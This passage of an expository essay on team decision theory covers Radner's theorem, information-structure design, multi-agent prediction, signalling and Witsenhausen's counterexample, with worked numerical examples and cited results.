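Only each enterprise's manager observes its local conditions μᵢ and λᵢ, and only the resource manager observes the total supply. Everyone knows q, which governs how the resource and the local decision affect each other. The resource manager announces a price based on the supply. Each enterprise manager replies with the quantity that would maximise the enterprise's profit at that price, and then everyone decides.

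That quantity depends on the local conditions only through μᵢ − qλᵢ, so the resource manager cannot recover μᵢ and λᵢ separately from the reply. The manager doesn't need them, because the best allocation gives each enterprise an equal share of the supply, plus or minus an amount proportional to the difference between its μᵢ − qλᵢ and the average. Groves and Radner proved that no richer report from the enterprises would raise the expected payoff. Any pricing formula works equally well if the price reveals the supply.

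The team still does worse than it would with complete communication, because each enterprise manager must choose Lᵢ without knowing Kᵢ, which depends on what the others asked for. The size of the loss depends on q and on the number of enterprises. If q² = 1/2 and everybody knows the supply in advance, the single exchange provides n/(n + 1) of the gain from complete communication, which is two-thirds with two enterprises, 91% with ten and 99% with a hundred. As the number of enterprises grows, the total loss levels off at a fixed amount, while the gain from communicating keeps growing.

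The order of the messages matters. If the enterprises sent their information first and the resource manager then replied, one exchange would be as good as complete communication in this model, because the manager could tell each enterprise what it needed to know about the others. Groves and Radner ruled out this order to study a case in which some uncertainty remains.

They also warned that the prices in their model are only messages. Enterprise managers who follow the team-optimal rules do not maximise profit at any common price. The exact results depend on output being quadratic, though Groves and Radner report approximate versions for other forms.

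### Local information in large teams

The loss from local information is proportionally small in a large team because averages are predictable. With a hundred enterprises, the average of μᵢ − qλᵢ hardly varies, so a manager who knows her own conditions and the total supply can work out almost exactly what she will receive.

Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, compared two patterns of communication in a team with many production processes. In both, the resource manager knows everything when dividing the resources. Process managers know only their own conditions in the first pattern and everyone's in the second. In large teams, sharing this extra information among process managers adds almost no value per process if the processes' random conditions are independent and identically distributed and the model meets some regularity assumptions.

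When each manager knows only her own needs, the team's performance depends heavily on whether those needs are independent. If a drought may affect all the enterprises at once, a manager who needs more water than usual can't tell whether she also needs more than the others, and her allocation depends on that comparison. Adding more enterprises does not help her, but one broadcast about the drought would.

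The result also measures the loss per process. Suppose ten agents compete for the shipyard's cheaper dock, and each order after the first still costs 45. If they see only their own prices, their best rule is for three agents to accept at 40 and the other seven to refuse everything, which earns 14.375. If they all compared prices, they would earn 19.98, because at least one of the ten prices is almost always 40. A full exchange of prices is worth 2.25 to two agents and about 5.6 to ten. The value per agent falls from about 1.1 to 0.6, but a designer who pays for one shared channel would care about the total, which more than doubles.

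### Executives as designers

MacCrimmon (1974), in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, asked sixty business and government executives to recommend an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation, which meant deciding what the staff should observe and who should tell whom. Few did any calculations. Six recommended the team-optimal system, and the rest relied on rules of thumb that were inefficient and sometimes contradicted each other.

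Some of the executives provided too little information. In some of their systems, a decision centre was supposed to act on information that nobody had arranged to send it. Other executives provided too much, including reports that cost more than they were worth and reports that nobody used.

In some cases, the extra information lowered expected profit even before the plantation paid for it, because of how the decisions depended on each other. The argument that more information never hurts a team still holds, because it compares the best rules under each structure. Suppose that agent 1 in the shipyard always accepts and agent 2 never does, for an expected payoff of 12. If agent 2 then learns its price and starts accepting at 40 because that looks like a good order, while agent 1 carries on as before, the expected payoff falls to 9.5. New rules for both agents would have raised it to 13.75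 with the same information. A designer who adds a report therefore has to revisit the rules of agents who don't receive it.

### Choosing which links to build

If experienced managers choose poorly, a designer might prefer to have a computer compare the options. Radner noted in 1962 that deciding what information to give each member was an important problem, but his theorems were about making the best use of information that the members already had. Summers, Li and Kamgarpour (2017), in *Information Structure Design in Team Decision Problems*, say that the design problem had received little formal attention since. They consider static teams with Gaussian uncertainty and quadratic costs, in which a computer can find the best rules for any given structure by solving linear equations. The designer has a list of possible links, each of which would give one agent one more measurement or message,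 and can afford to build k of them. (A designer who splits a set of documents among several language models faces a similar choice.)

Trying every combination of links quickly becomes impractical as the number of links grows. There are 70 ways to choose 4 links out of 8, and more than 10²³ ways to choose 40 out of 80. Summers and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm instead. It computes the team's best result with each remaining link added, keeps the link that helps most, and repeats until it has k links. Choosing 40 links out of 80 this way takes 2,420 evaluations.

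A greedy algorithm would be guaranteed to find a near-optimal set of links if links had diminishing returns, meaning that adding links never made another link more useful. Summers and colleagues give a small example where this condition fails. Two agents both see one random quantity, and each of two possible links would let a different agent see a second quantity as well. With costs turned into payoffs, the team's payoff is 2 without links, 2.5 with either link and 4 with both. Either link alone adds 0.5, but both together add 2, because each agent should respond more strongly to the second quantity when the other responds to it too.

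In the shipyard example, this can mislead a greedy designer. Starting with no observations, the designer would find that observing either price alone adds nothing, and might stop before discovering that observing both is worth 1.75. A message from agent 1 is also useless until agent 1 has something to report, so the designer would have to consider adding the observation and the message together.

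The algorithm did fairly well on small random problems. Summers and colleagues generated several hundred teams of four agents, each with two possible additional measurements, and had the algorithm choose four of the eight. It matched the best possible choice about 80% of the time, and its worst result was 25% worse than the best possible. They kept the problems small so that they could check every combination. The tests therefore don't show how close the algorithm comes to the best choice in the large power and transport networks they had in mind.

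## What must each agent predict about the others?

Once the designer has fixed the information structure, each agent still needs a decision rule, and the best rule for one agent depends on the others' rules. In the shipyard example, an agent that accepts an order at 40 adds 20 to the payoff if its colleague refuses, but subtracts 5 if its colleague also accepts, because the second order costs 45 to fill. The agent can't see what its colleague will do, but if the colleague accepts only at 40, the two cases are equally likely, so accepting at 40 adds 7.5 on average. Accepting at 24 would add 4 or subtract 21, so the agent should refuse orders at that price.

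To work this out, the agent must know how often its colleague sees a price of 40 and what its colleague does at each price. It must also know what its colleague is able to do. If a broken phone line prevents the colleague from accepting anything, the agent should accept at both prices and earn 12 on average. An agent that doesn't know about the phone line will keep refusing orders at 24 and earn 10.

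### The person-by-person condition

Suppose that every agent except agent i already has a rule. The expected team payoff is an average, over everything agent i might observe, of the expected payoff given that observation. Agent i can choose a separate action for each observation, so it does best by making each of these conditional expectations as large as possible. Its action αᵢ(yᵢ) should therefore be the a that maximises

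E[ω(x, α₁(y₁), ..., a, ..., αₙ(yₙ)) | yᵢ],

where a stands in the place of agent i's action and every other agent's action is whatever its rule gives. A set of rules is person-by-person optimal when this holds for all the agents at once.

For agent i, the other agents' actions are additional uncertain quantities. The prior and the functions ηⱼ give the probability of each observation the others may have made, given yᵢ. The rules αⱼ then map those observations to actions.

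Agent i rarely needs the whole distribution of those actions. For example, if Arrow's manager finds a stock of 0.8, delivering slightly more than an amount a increases joint production only if the other manager delivers more than a. She therefore needs only the probability of that, and she should keep increasing her delivery as long as it exceeds the 1/4 she gives up in side use. If the other manager delivers everything up to a ceiling of 1/2, that probability is 1 − a for a below 1/2 and zero from there on, so she should stop at 1/2 too.

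Sometimes she would need no prediction at all. Suppose the payoff is a sum of separate terms,

ω(x, a₁, ..., aₙ) = u₁(x, a₁) + ... + uₙ(x, aₙ).

Agent i's action then affects only uᵢ, so the agent can maximise E[uᵢ(x, aᵢ) | yᵢ] and ignore the other agents, even if their observations are closely related to its own. This is why the two shipyard agents gained nothing from messages when the second order cost the same as the first.

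### Printers and ink

A firm makes printers in one factory and ink in another, and one agent runs each factory. Agent i chooses aᵢ, the amount by which its output will exceed the usual level (a negative number is a cut). The state θ is how far demand for both products is above normal. The payoff is

2θ(a₁ + a₂) − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂.

The squared terms penalize large changes in output, and the last term describes how the actions interact. When q is negative, extra printers make extra ink more valuable, so the agents should raise or lower output together. When q is positive, the products compete, so each agent should raise output less if it expects the other to raise its own. For printers and ink, let q = −0.5.

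Each agent surveys demand separately and gets the result yᵢ = θ + error. The demand θ and the two errors are independent, each with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of a survey result is noise, so an agent's best estimate of θ is yᵢ/2. Its best estimate of the other agent's survey result is also yᵢ/2, because the other agent's error is zero on average.

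The expected payoff is highest where its derivative with respect to the agent's own action is zero, which gives

a₁ = E[θ | y₁] − q · E[a₂ | y₁].

The first term is agent 1's estimate of demand, and the second is its prediction of agent 2's action, weighted by how much the actions interact. *Equilibrium Solutions in Two-Person Quadratic Decision Problems with Static Information Structures* (Başar, 1975) derives the same two-part form for any two decision makers with quadratic costs, even if their objectives differ.

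If agent 2 multiplies its survey result by k, agent 1 should predict an action of k·y₁/2, and so should multiply its own result by (1 − qk)/2. Both agents are doing the best they can when k = (1 − qk)/2. The solution is

aᵢ = yᵢ/(2 + q),

and the expected payoff is 2/(2 + q). With q = −0.5, each agent multiplies its survey result by 2/3 and the team earns 1.33. The table compares this with other ways of choosing.

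| What each agent sees | How it chooses | Action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own survey | Ignores the other agent | yᵢ/2 | 1.25 |
| Its own survey | Puts its estimate of θ into the full-information rule | yᵢ | 1.00 |
| Its own survey | Predicts the other agent correctly | 2yᵢ/3 | 1.33 |
| One survey that both see | Best rule | y | 2.00 |
| Both surveys | Best rule | 2(y₁ + y₂)/3 | 2.67 |

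If both agents knew θ, each agent's best action would be 2θ. The second row keeps this rule but replaces θ with an estimate, which gives 2 · yᵢ/2 = yᵢ. The poor result is surprising because a single decision maker could safely choose this way. Radner's 1962 paper showed that this separation of estimating from deciding doesn't work in teams with quadratic payoffs. According to Gattami, in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling*, researchers had believed for a while that it did.

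Suppose agent 1's survey result is 1. Under the shortcut, it raises output by 1, which would be right if agent 2 also raised output by 1. But agent 1 should expect agent 2 to have a result of only 0.5 and, using the same shortcut, to raise output by 0.5. Agent 1's best reply is then 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. An agent using the shortcut acts as if the other agent had seen the same survey. When both do see the same survey, the shortcut is the best rule and yields 2.00.

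So two agents who share one survey do better than two agents with a survey each, although the pair with separate surveys has more information about demand between them. Exchanging results would raise that pair's payoff from 1.33 to 2.67. A single shared survey achieves half of this gain because each agent knows exactly what the other will do, even though neither learns more about θ. The order reverses when the actions compete. At q = 0.5, a shared survey earns 0.67 and separate surveys earn 0.80, since agents who make the same mistake then interfere with each other. The shortcut also becomes too cautious instead of too bold, and earns 0.78, slightly more than the 0.75 from ignoring the other agent.

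### Predicting again and again

The agents could also have found the factor of 2/3 by repeated prediction. Suppose each begins by ignoring the other and multiplies its survey result by 0.5. If each expects the other to use 0.5, its best factor is (1 + 0.5 · 0.5)/2 = 0.625. The best reply to 0.625 is 0.656, the next is 0.664, and the factors approach 2/3.

Each round reduces the remaining error to a quarter. One factor of a half comes from the interaction, and a second comes from how well one survey predicts the other. In practice, two replies are nearly enough. The payoff rises from 1.25 to 1.328 after one reply and to 1.333 after two.

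Başar later studied this process for agents with different priors, as described earlier. For agents with a shared prior, his 1975 paper already gives a convergence condition that does not depend on the probability distribution. In the printer example, the condition is that q lies between −1 and 1. *Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems* (1978) extends the approach from two decision makers to any number, again finding the best rules as the limit of a convergent sequence.

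### Radner's theorem

Repeated prediction can only lead to rules that are person-by-person optimal. The two agents in the A/B table could therefore stay at B forever. Radner's theorem describes a class of static teams in which this can't happen.

Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, state a more general version of the theorem, which draws on later work by Krainak, Speyer and Marcus. They write it for costs. For payoffs, it requires the following:

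- each action is a number or a list of numbers, with no upper or lower limit;
- in every state, the payoff is a smooth and concave function of all the actions taken together;
- the expected payoff has an upper bound, and certain expectations are finite.

A payoff function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, so the graph has no separate peaks. When the payoff is concave, a set of rules is team-optimal if its expected payoff is finite and, for every agent, the expected derivative of the payoff with respect to that agent's action is zero given anything the agent may observe. If the payoff is strictly concave, no other set of rules is as good.

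The proof is short. Call the rules in question α* and let α be any other set. A smooth concave function never rises above its tangent, so in every state

ω(x, α(y)) ≤ ω(x, α*(y)) + Σᵢ (∂ω/∂aᵢ) · (αᵢ(yᵢ) − αᵢ*(yᵢ)),

with the derivatives taken at α*. Now average each term of the sum over everything that agent i doesn't know. The difference between its two actions depends only on yᵢ, so it stays fixed, while the derivative averages to zero. Every term therefore vanishes and α earns no more than α*. Agents that cannot improve the payoff separately cannot improve it together either.

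The earlier examples of agents getting stuck each violate one of the conditions. In the A/B table and the shipyard, an agent has only two options, so there is no derivative to set to zero. Arrow's payoff is concave, but it depends on the smaller of two deliveries, so it has a kink wherever the deliveries are equal, including where both managers deliver nothing.

It also isn't enough for the payoff to be concave in each agent's action separately. Let q = 1.5 in the printer formula. The rule yᵢ/(2 + q) still satisfies the person-by-person condition, and earns 0.57. But if agent 1 always chose 100 and agent 2 always chose −100, the team would earn 10,000 whatever the demand, and larger numbers would earn more still. Neither agent can discover this alone because each would be making its large change while the other stayed near zero. (A real factory would run out of capacity, of course, but the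 formula has no capacity limit in it.)

Linear rules are best in the Gaussian case because the best reply to a linear rule is also linear. If quantities are jointly Gaussian, the best estimate of one from another is a linear function. So if agent 2's rule is linear, agent 1's prediction of its action is linear in y₁, as is agent 1's estimate of θ. With a quadratic payoff, agent 1's best reply is a sum of these two estimates with fixed weights, so it is linear too. Finding the rules then means solving linear equations for their coefficients. Radner's theorem guarantees that the solution beats every other set of rules, including nonlinear ones.

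The best rule is linear here because demand θ and the survey errors are Gaussian. If θ were instead either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the survey error were still Gaussian, an agent's estimate of θ would be tanh(yᵢ), an S-shaped curve that never goes above 1. A survey result of 10 would then call for almost the same action as a result of 3, which no linear rule can produce. The theorem would still apply, since it does not assume Gaussian distributions, but the best rule would no longer be linear.

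### How far the result extends

Later work has relaxed most of the conditions. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies for a Class of Static and Sequential Dynamic Teams* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) lists an extension to exponential costs, which penalise large losses more heavily than quadratic ones. *Team Decision Theory for Linear Continuous-Time Systems* obtains a counterpart for two agents who act continuously over time, and *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (2015) shows that linear rules remain best for an infinite sequence of agents in a Gaussian setting. Ho and Chu's *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* extends the linear result to some, but not all, dynamic teams.

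Yüksel and Saldi showed that the payoff need not be concave (or, equivalently, the cost convex) in every state. In their example, two agents each choose a number between 1 and 2. In 90% of states the cost is the sum of the squared distances from 2, which is convex. In the other 10% it is a sum of square roots, which is concave. Both agents learn only whether the state is in a particular tenth of the range, where the cost is quadratic. They can therefore never tell that they are in a square-root state, and the expected cost given what they know is always convex.

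A team problem is concave if the payoff is concave after averaging over whatever the agents could not learn even by pooling their observations. Yüksel and Saldi also give a weaker condition that every concave team problem must meet, which is that the payoff is concave after averaging given only the agents' common knowledge. The two conditions are equivalent when all the agents observe the same thing. Otherwise, a problem can meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one, and the designer then has to check concavity some other way.

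For yes-or-no decisions, *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (2012) replaces concavity with conditions that a computer can check in reasonable time. It also lets groups of agents revise their decisions jointly, one group after another. In the A/B table, a group of two is the whole team, so it would switch directly to A.

A different line of work drops the prior. Instead of an average, the agents guard against the worst state. In one of Gattami's examples, agent 1 sees x₁ + x₃, agent 2 sees x₂ + x₃, and they want their actions to add up to x₃. The cost is

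(a₁ + a₂ − x₃)² + 4a₂²,

so it is better to leave most of the work to agent 1. Gattami found that agent 1 should multiply what it sees by 0.5 and agent 2 should multiply what it sees by 0.2. The cost then never exceeds 0.4 times x₁² + x₂² + x₃², whereas doing nothing could cost the full amount. The best rules are again linear, and neither agent needs to know how likely any state is. Each still relies on the other using the right multiplier.

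### What the agents must know about each other

Gupta and colleagues say that the noise statistics and the equations that determine what each agent observes are common knowledge in a team. In the printer example, the agents need to agree on four things besides the payoff for their predictions to be correct.

- **The prior.** Suppose agent 2 thinks that θ has variance 4 instead of 1, and assumes that agent 1 thinks so too. It will trust its survey more and expect agent 1 to do the same, so it will multiply its result by 4/3. Agent 1, who expects 2/3, will be wrong by a factor of two. If the variance is really 1, the payoff falls from 1.33 to 0.44.
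- **The information structure.** Agent 1 needs to know that agent 2 has a survey and how accurate it is.
- **The possible actions.** If the ink factory is already at full capacity, agent 2 can't raise output however good its survey looks.
- **The rules.** An agent that knows everything about its colleague's survey and factory still can't predict output without knowing how the colleague responds to the survey.

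To see how much mistakes about accuracy and ability reduce the team's payoff, suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 is as described above and uses the rule that would be best if that were true. Agent 2 knows the truth about itself and knows agent 1's rule, so it chooses the best response to that rule. The table compares the resulting payoff with the payoff the team would get if agent 1 also knew the truth. The right half shows the same comparison for a stronger interaction.

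| What agent 2 is really like | q = −0.5, agent 1 knows | q = −0.5, agent 1 is mistaken | q = −0.9, agent 1 knows | q = −0.9, agent 1 is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As agent 1 believes | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Observes θ exactly | 2.29 | 2.22 | 4.03 | 3.47 |
| Survey error has variance 9 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cannot change its output | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With the weaker interaction, the mistakes reduce the payoff by between 3% and 11%, which a designer might tolerate. With the stronger one, agent 1 relies more on agent 2, and overestimating agent 2's ability reduces the payoff by two-thirds, because agent 1 makes printers for ink that never arrives. Underestimating a colleague also reduces the payoff in these examples, but by less.

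An agent's mistakes about itself can be much worse. If agent 2's survey error has variance 9 and neither agent knows it, both will multiply their results by 2/3 at q = −0.5. The team then loses 2.22 on average, whereas leaving output unchanged would have earned zero. An engineer who can test only one thing should probably test whether each agent knows how good its own information is.

### Prediction in distributed AI

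In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, who built groups of problem-solving programs, also treated prediction as central to coordination. In *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, Jennings defines coordination as a process in which an agent reasons about its own actions and the anticipated actions of others to try to make the group act coherently. He credits a 1987 paper by Malone with the idea that a group could coordinate perfectly if every agent had infinite processing power and complete knowledge of the others' goals, actions and interactions.

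Jennings thought this was infeasible for any group of reasonable complexity. Agents cannot keep each other informed of everything because communication channels have limited capacity. He argued that even in fairly small groups, working out in detail what every agent should do would take far more effort than the improvement justified. A single agent controlling all the others would face the same limits, and the group would stop working if that agent failed.

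Team theory requires agents to know less than Malone's ideal does. An agent needs to know its colleagues' rules and the probabilities of what they have seen, but not their actual observations or actions. With this knowledge, the team in the printer example earns half of what it would earn by pooling the surveys. Even complete knowledge of what the others are doing would not guarantee a good result, because two agents can both know that they are choosing B and still do badly.

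Predictions can also go wrong when an agent guesses a rule from behaviour. Jennings describes a robot that sees another robot heading for exit 2, concludes that it will leave that way, and so chooses exit 1. But the other robot is only collecting something near exit 2 and intends to leave by exit 1, so both end up at the same exit. He concludes that an outside observer can't tell whether agents have coordinated, since they may try and fail, or act alike without trying. When it starts to rain, people sitting in a park will all run to the only tree, and each would do so whatever the others did. Performers in a dance that ends at the same tree make the same movements, but each performer's movements depend on the others'.

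Predicting other agents is easier if some of the interaction can be removed. Jennings notes that adding more of a shared resource removes the conflict over it, whereas a dependency between goals is part of the problem itself. For example, a shipyard's agents would not need to predict each other if it had a second efficient dock. But printing requires ink, and investing in more printer factories would not change that.

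For the dependencies that remain, Jennings proposed commitments, which are pledges to do something that make an agent predictable to others. A commitment may be conditional, such as a promise to play cricket tomorrow if it is sunny. A decision rule in team theory is an extreme case because it amounts to a conditional commitment for each thing the agent may observe. Jennings also wanted agents to have rules for reconsidering their commitments when circumstances change. A complete decision rule doesn't need these for circumstances the designer considered, but they are useful when real agents meet circumstances the designer didn't consider.

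### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent with no agreed rules to go by faces a regress. In the printer example, agent 1 must predict agent 2's action, which depends on agent 2's prediction of agent 1's action, which depends on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 expects, and so on. Write E₁ and E₂ for each agent's expectation given its own survey. Substituting each agent's best reply into the other's gives

a₁ = E₁θ − q·E₁E₂θ + q²·E₁E₂E₁θ − ...

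The second term contains agent 1's estimate of agent 2's estimate of demand. The third contains agent 1's estimate of agent 2's estimate of agent 1's estimate of demand. With q = −0.5, the series is y₁/2 + y₁/8 + y₁/32 + .... Its partial sums are y₁ times the earlier values 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656, so each round of prediction adds one more level of beliefs.

Here the series has a finite sum. Agents could work out the team-optimal rules without communicating, provided that the prior, the payoff and the information structure were common knowledge and each could rely on the other's reasoning. They would reach the same answer because only one set of rules is person-by-person optimal. In the A/B table, the same reasoning does not determine which action to choose, however many levels of beliefs the agents add.

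Rules agreed beforehand end the regress in both cases. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will multiply its survey result by 2/3, it can predict agent 2's action in one step. It doesn't need to consider what agent 2 thinks about agent 1, because the designer allowed for that when choosing the 2/3. An agent that only carries out its own rule doesn't need to predict the other's action at all. It multiplies its result by 2/3, and the designer has already worked through the beliefs about beliefs for every survey result the agents might see.

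The agreement does not require the day's facts to be common knowledge, and often they can't be. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that agents cannot gain common knowledge of a new fact by sending messages over a channel that may lose them. Adding acknowledgements doesn't help, because the sender of the last one can't know whether it arrived.

Suppose that in the earlier A/B example, (A, A) is worth 10 on good days and nothing on bad ones, while (B, B) is always worth 6. Half of all days are good. Only agent 1 sees what kind of day it is, and on good days it sends agent 2 a message that gets lost 10% of the time. They agree that agent 1 will choose A on good days, that agent 2 will choose A if it receives the message, and that both will otherwise choose B. On a good day they earn 10 with probability 90% and nothing with probability 10%, an average of 9. Over all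 days they average 7.5, compared with 6 if they always chose B, even though it is never common knowledge that the day is good.

To guard against a lost message, a designer might have agent 2 acknowledge it and let agent 1 choose A only if the acknowledgement arrives. If acknowledgements also get lost 10% of the time, this rule lowers the average on good days from 9 to 8.7. The agents earn 6 when the first message is lost, but nothing when the message arrives and its acknowledgement is lost. Agent 1 would do better to choose A even without an acknowledgement, because there is still a 47% chance that agent 2 got the message, and A is the better choice whenever that chance is above 3/8.

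## What changes when one agent's action alters what another sees?

Most of the worked examples so far have been static teams. In a dynamic team, an action affects the payoff and also informs or misleads any agent that sees its effects.

In the shipyard, agent 2 can learn agent 1's price by watching whether agent 1 accepts its order, which works as well as a message. But a refusal reveals a price of 24 only if agent 1's rule is to accept at 40 and refuse at 24. If agent 1 accepted at both prices, agent 2 would learn nothing by watching. Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, call this communication through actions "signalling".

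Actions can also spoil a colleague's information. Suppose the printer factory acts first, and the ink factory's agent then asks shops how many more printers they want. Each extra printer already delivered lowers the answer by one, so agent 2 sees

y₂ = θ + error − a₁.

The payoff is the same as before, with q = −0.5.

| Situation | Rules | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Printers don't affect the survey | Each agent multiplies its result by 2/3 | 1.33 |
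| Printers affect the survey | The same rules | 0.05 |
| Printers affect the survey | Best linear rules: a₁ = 0.29y₁, a₂ = 0.49y₂ | 0.79 |
| Printers affect the survey, but agent 2 also learns y₁ | a₁ = y₁, a₂ = 5y₁/6 + (y₂ + a₁)/3 | 2.17 |

Under the old rules, agent 2's survey shows only a third of any rise in demand, because new printers meet the rest. Agent 2 is also misled when agent 1 overestimates demand. Agent 1 then makes too many printers, the shops report less unmet demand, and agent 2 cuts ink production just as the extra printers arrive. Under the best linear rules, agent 1 responds much less to its own survey, partly to keep agent 2's survey useful. So agent 1 has to predict both what agent 2 will do and how agent 2 will interpret the effects of agent 1's action.

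In the last row, agent 2 knows agent 1's survey result and rule, so it can work out a₁ and add it back to y₂. The team earns exactly what it would if agent 2 knew y₁ and the printers had no effect on the survey.

### Three kinds of information structure

Whether an agent can undo a colleague's influence in this way depends on what it knows about the colleague's information. Control theorists distinguish three classes of information structure on this basis. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one agent's action can affect what the next agent observes, and the brackets list what each agent knows.

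- **Classical:** agent 1 (y₁) → agent 2 (y₁, y₂) → agent 3 (y₁, y₂, y₃). Every agent knows everything that earlier agents knew, as if they all shared one memory.
- **Partially nested:** agent 1 (y₁) → agent 2 (y₁, y₂), while agent 3 (y₃) neither affects the others' observations nor is affected by them. Whoever observes the effects of an action also knows what the actor knew.
- **Nonclassical:** agent 1 (y₁) → agent 2 (y₂). Agent 2 observes the effects of agent 1's action without knowing what agent 1 knew.

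A static team is partially nested because no agent's action affects what another sees. In the classification that Yüksel and Saldi set out following Witsenhausen, an agent that acts several times counts as a separate agent each time. A single agent with perfect memory therefore has a classical structure. If it forgets what it saw but still observes the results of its actions, the structure becomes nonclassical, even with no other agents.

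### Turning a partially nested team into a static one

Ho and Chu's 1972 paper deals with linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, usually shortened to LQG. In these, observations are linear in the state and the actions, the cost is quadratic, and the random quantities are jointly Gaussian. Agent j's observation has the form

yⱼ = Cⱼx + Σᵢ Dᵢⱼaᵢ,

where the sum covers the agents whose actions affect agent j's observation, and the matrices Cⱼ and Dᵢⱼ specify how strongly each quantity enters.

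In a partially nested team, agent j knows everything that the agents whose actions affect its observation yⱼ knew. It also knows their rules, so it can calculate their actions and subtract their contribution from yⱼ. This leaves Cⱼx, which no agent can affect. Agent j can also reconstruct yⱼ from Cⱼx, so it can choose the same actions whether its information includes yⱼ or Cⱼx.

In the new problem, an agent's action still affects the payoff but no longer changes what anyone can learn, so the problem is a static team. Its attainable costs are the same as in the original problem. If the cost is convex, Radner's theorem applies and linear rules are best. Each subtraction is also linear, so the best rules remain linear in the original observations.

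The argument requires rules that give one definite action for each observation, since an agent can't calculate the result of another agent's random choice. Mahajan and Yüksel note that this requirement doesn't worsen the team's best possible performance, because no agent in such a team can benefit from randomising when the other agents' rules are fixed. Outside the LQG case, Ho and Chu extended the method to some nonlinear systems, but Mahajan, Martins and colleagues wrote in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (2012) that not much was known about other partially nested teams.

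### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Linear rules are best for LQG problems with one decision maker, so it was natural to expect the same of LQG teams. In 1968, Witsenhausen published a counterexample with only two agents. A quantity x₀ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Agent 1 sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, giving

x₁ = x₀ + u₁.

Agent 2 sees only the noisy reading

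y = x₁ + v,

where v has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and is independent of x₀. Agent 2 then chooses u₂, which should be as close to x₁ as possible. Together they want to minimise the expected value of

k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

Only agent 1's action carries a penalty. Agent 1 sees x₀ exactly, while agent 2 sees only y, an imprecise observation of x₁. The information structure is nonclassical because u₁ affects y and agent 2 doesn't know x₀. Agent 2's best reply to any rule agent 1 uses is its best estimate of x₁ given y, so the hard part is choosing agent 1's rule.

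Researchers usually compare results at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. The penalty for moving the state is then 0.04 for one unit and 1 for five units. If agent 1 does nothing, agent 2's expected squared error is 25/26, or 0.9615. If agent 1 cancels the state completely, agent 2 has nothing left to estimate, but the average penalty for agent 1's effort is 1.

A linear rule u₁ = −a·x₀ lies between these two. Agent 2 then faces a narrower bell curve, and its error is P/(P + 1) if x₁ has variance P. To bring the error down to 0.5, agent 1 must remove four-fifths of the state, which takes 0.64 in effort.

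*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves that the lowest cost linear rules can achieve at the benchmark is exactly 0.96. Two different rules achieve it, one removing about 4% of the state and the other about 96%. Their average removes half and has a cost of 1.11, even with agent 2's best reply. In a team that meets the conditions of Radner's theorem, averaging two equally good sets of rules could not increase the cost.

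Both linear solutions are also person-by-person optimal, since the best reply to a linear rule is linear. Agents that start with linear rules and adjust them one at a time will therefore never find a nonlinear one.

### Moving the state onto separate points

Agent 1 can do much better by moving every positive state to 4 and every negative one to −4, at an average cost of about 0.363. Agent 2 then only has to distinguish two values eight units apart. It will almost always get this right, because the noise would have to exceed four standard deviations in the wrong direction to cause an error. Zhu and Başar show that the total cost is below 0.3742, less than two-fifths of the best linear cost.

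A linear rule can make agent 2's estimate precise only by making x₁ small. If x₁ is instead limited to separate points, it can remain large because agent 2 only has to tell those points apart. Agent 1 is in effect sending a digital message through the position of the state.

With two points, agent 1 must still move some states a long way. Moving a state of 12 to 4, for example, incurs a penalty of 2.56. Using more points shortens the moves, but the points must stay far enough apart for agent 2 to distinguish them. If agent 1 moves each state to the nearest multiple of 6.7, the penalty is about 0.15 for the moves and about 0.02 for agent 2's errors, or roughly 0.17 in total.

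The best rules found by computer have this staircase shape, but the steps slope slightly. With sloped steps, agent 1 moves each state a little less, which reduces its effort by more than it increases agent 2's error. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), rules of roughly this shape are locally optimal.

*Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reports a sloped staircase with a cost of 0.16692462. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) starts with a random choice among steps and gradually reduces the randomness, to avoid settling too early on a poor staircase. The table compares their results with those of simpler rules.

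| Agent 1's rule | Cost at k = 0.2, σ = 5 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the state | 1 | Zhu and Başar |
| Do nothing | 0.96154 | Zhu and Başar |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 | Zhu and Başar |
| Witsenhausen's two points, 5 and −5 | 0.404253 | Mehmetoglu and colleagues |
| Best two points | 0.3648 | Zhu and Başar |
| Two steps on each side of zero | 0.190 | Mehmetoglu and colleagues |
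| Four sloped steps on each side | 0.16692462 | Kron and colleagues |
| Five sloped steps on each side | 0.16692291 | Mehmetoglu and colleagues |

Mehmetoglu and colleagues list the best linear cost as 0.961852, which must be slightly too high because doing nothing is a linear rule and has a lower cost. The lowest known cost comes from a local search by Tseng and Tang (2017), in *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's counterexample*. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reports that this search outperformed all previous attempts. The best known cost is therefore below 0.16692291, and the best linear cost is more than five times as high.

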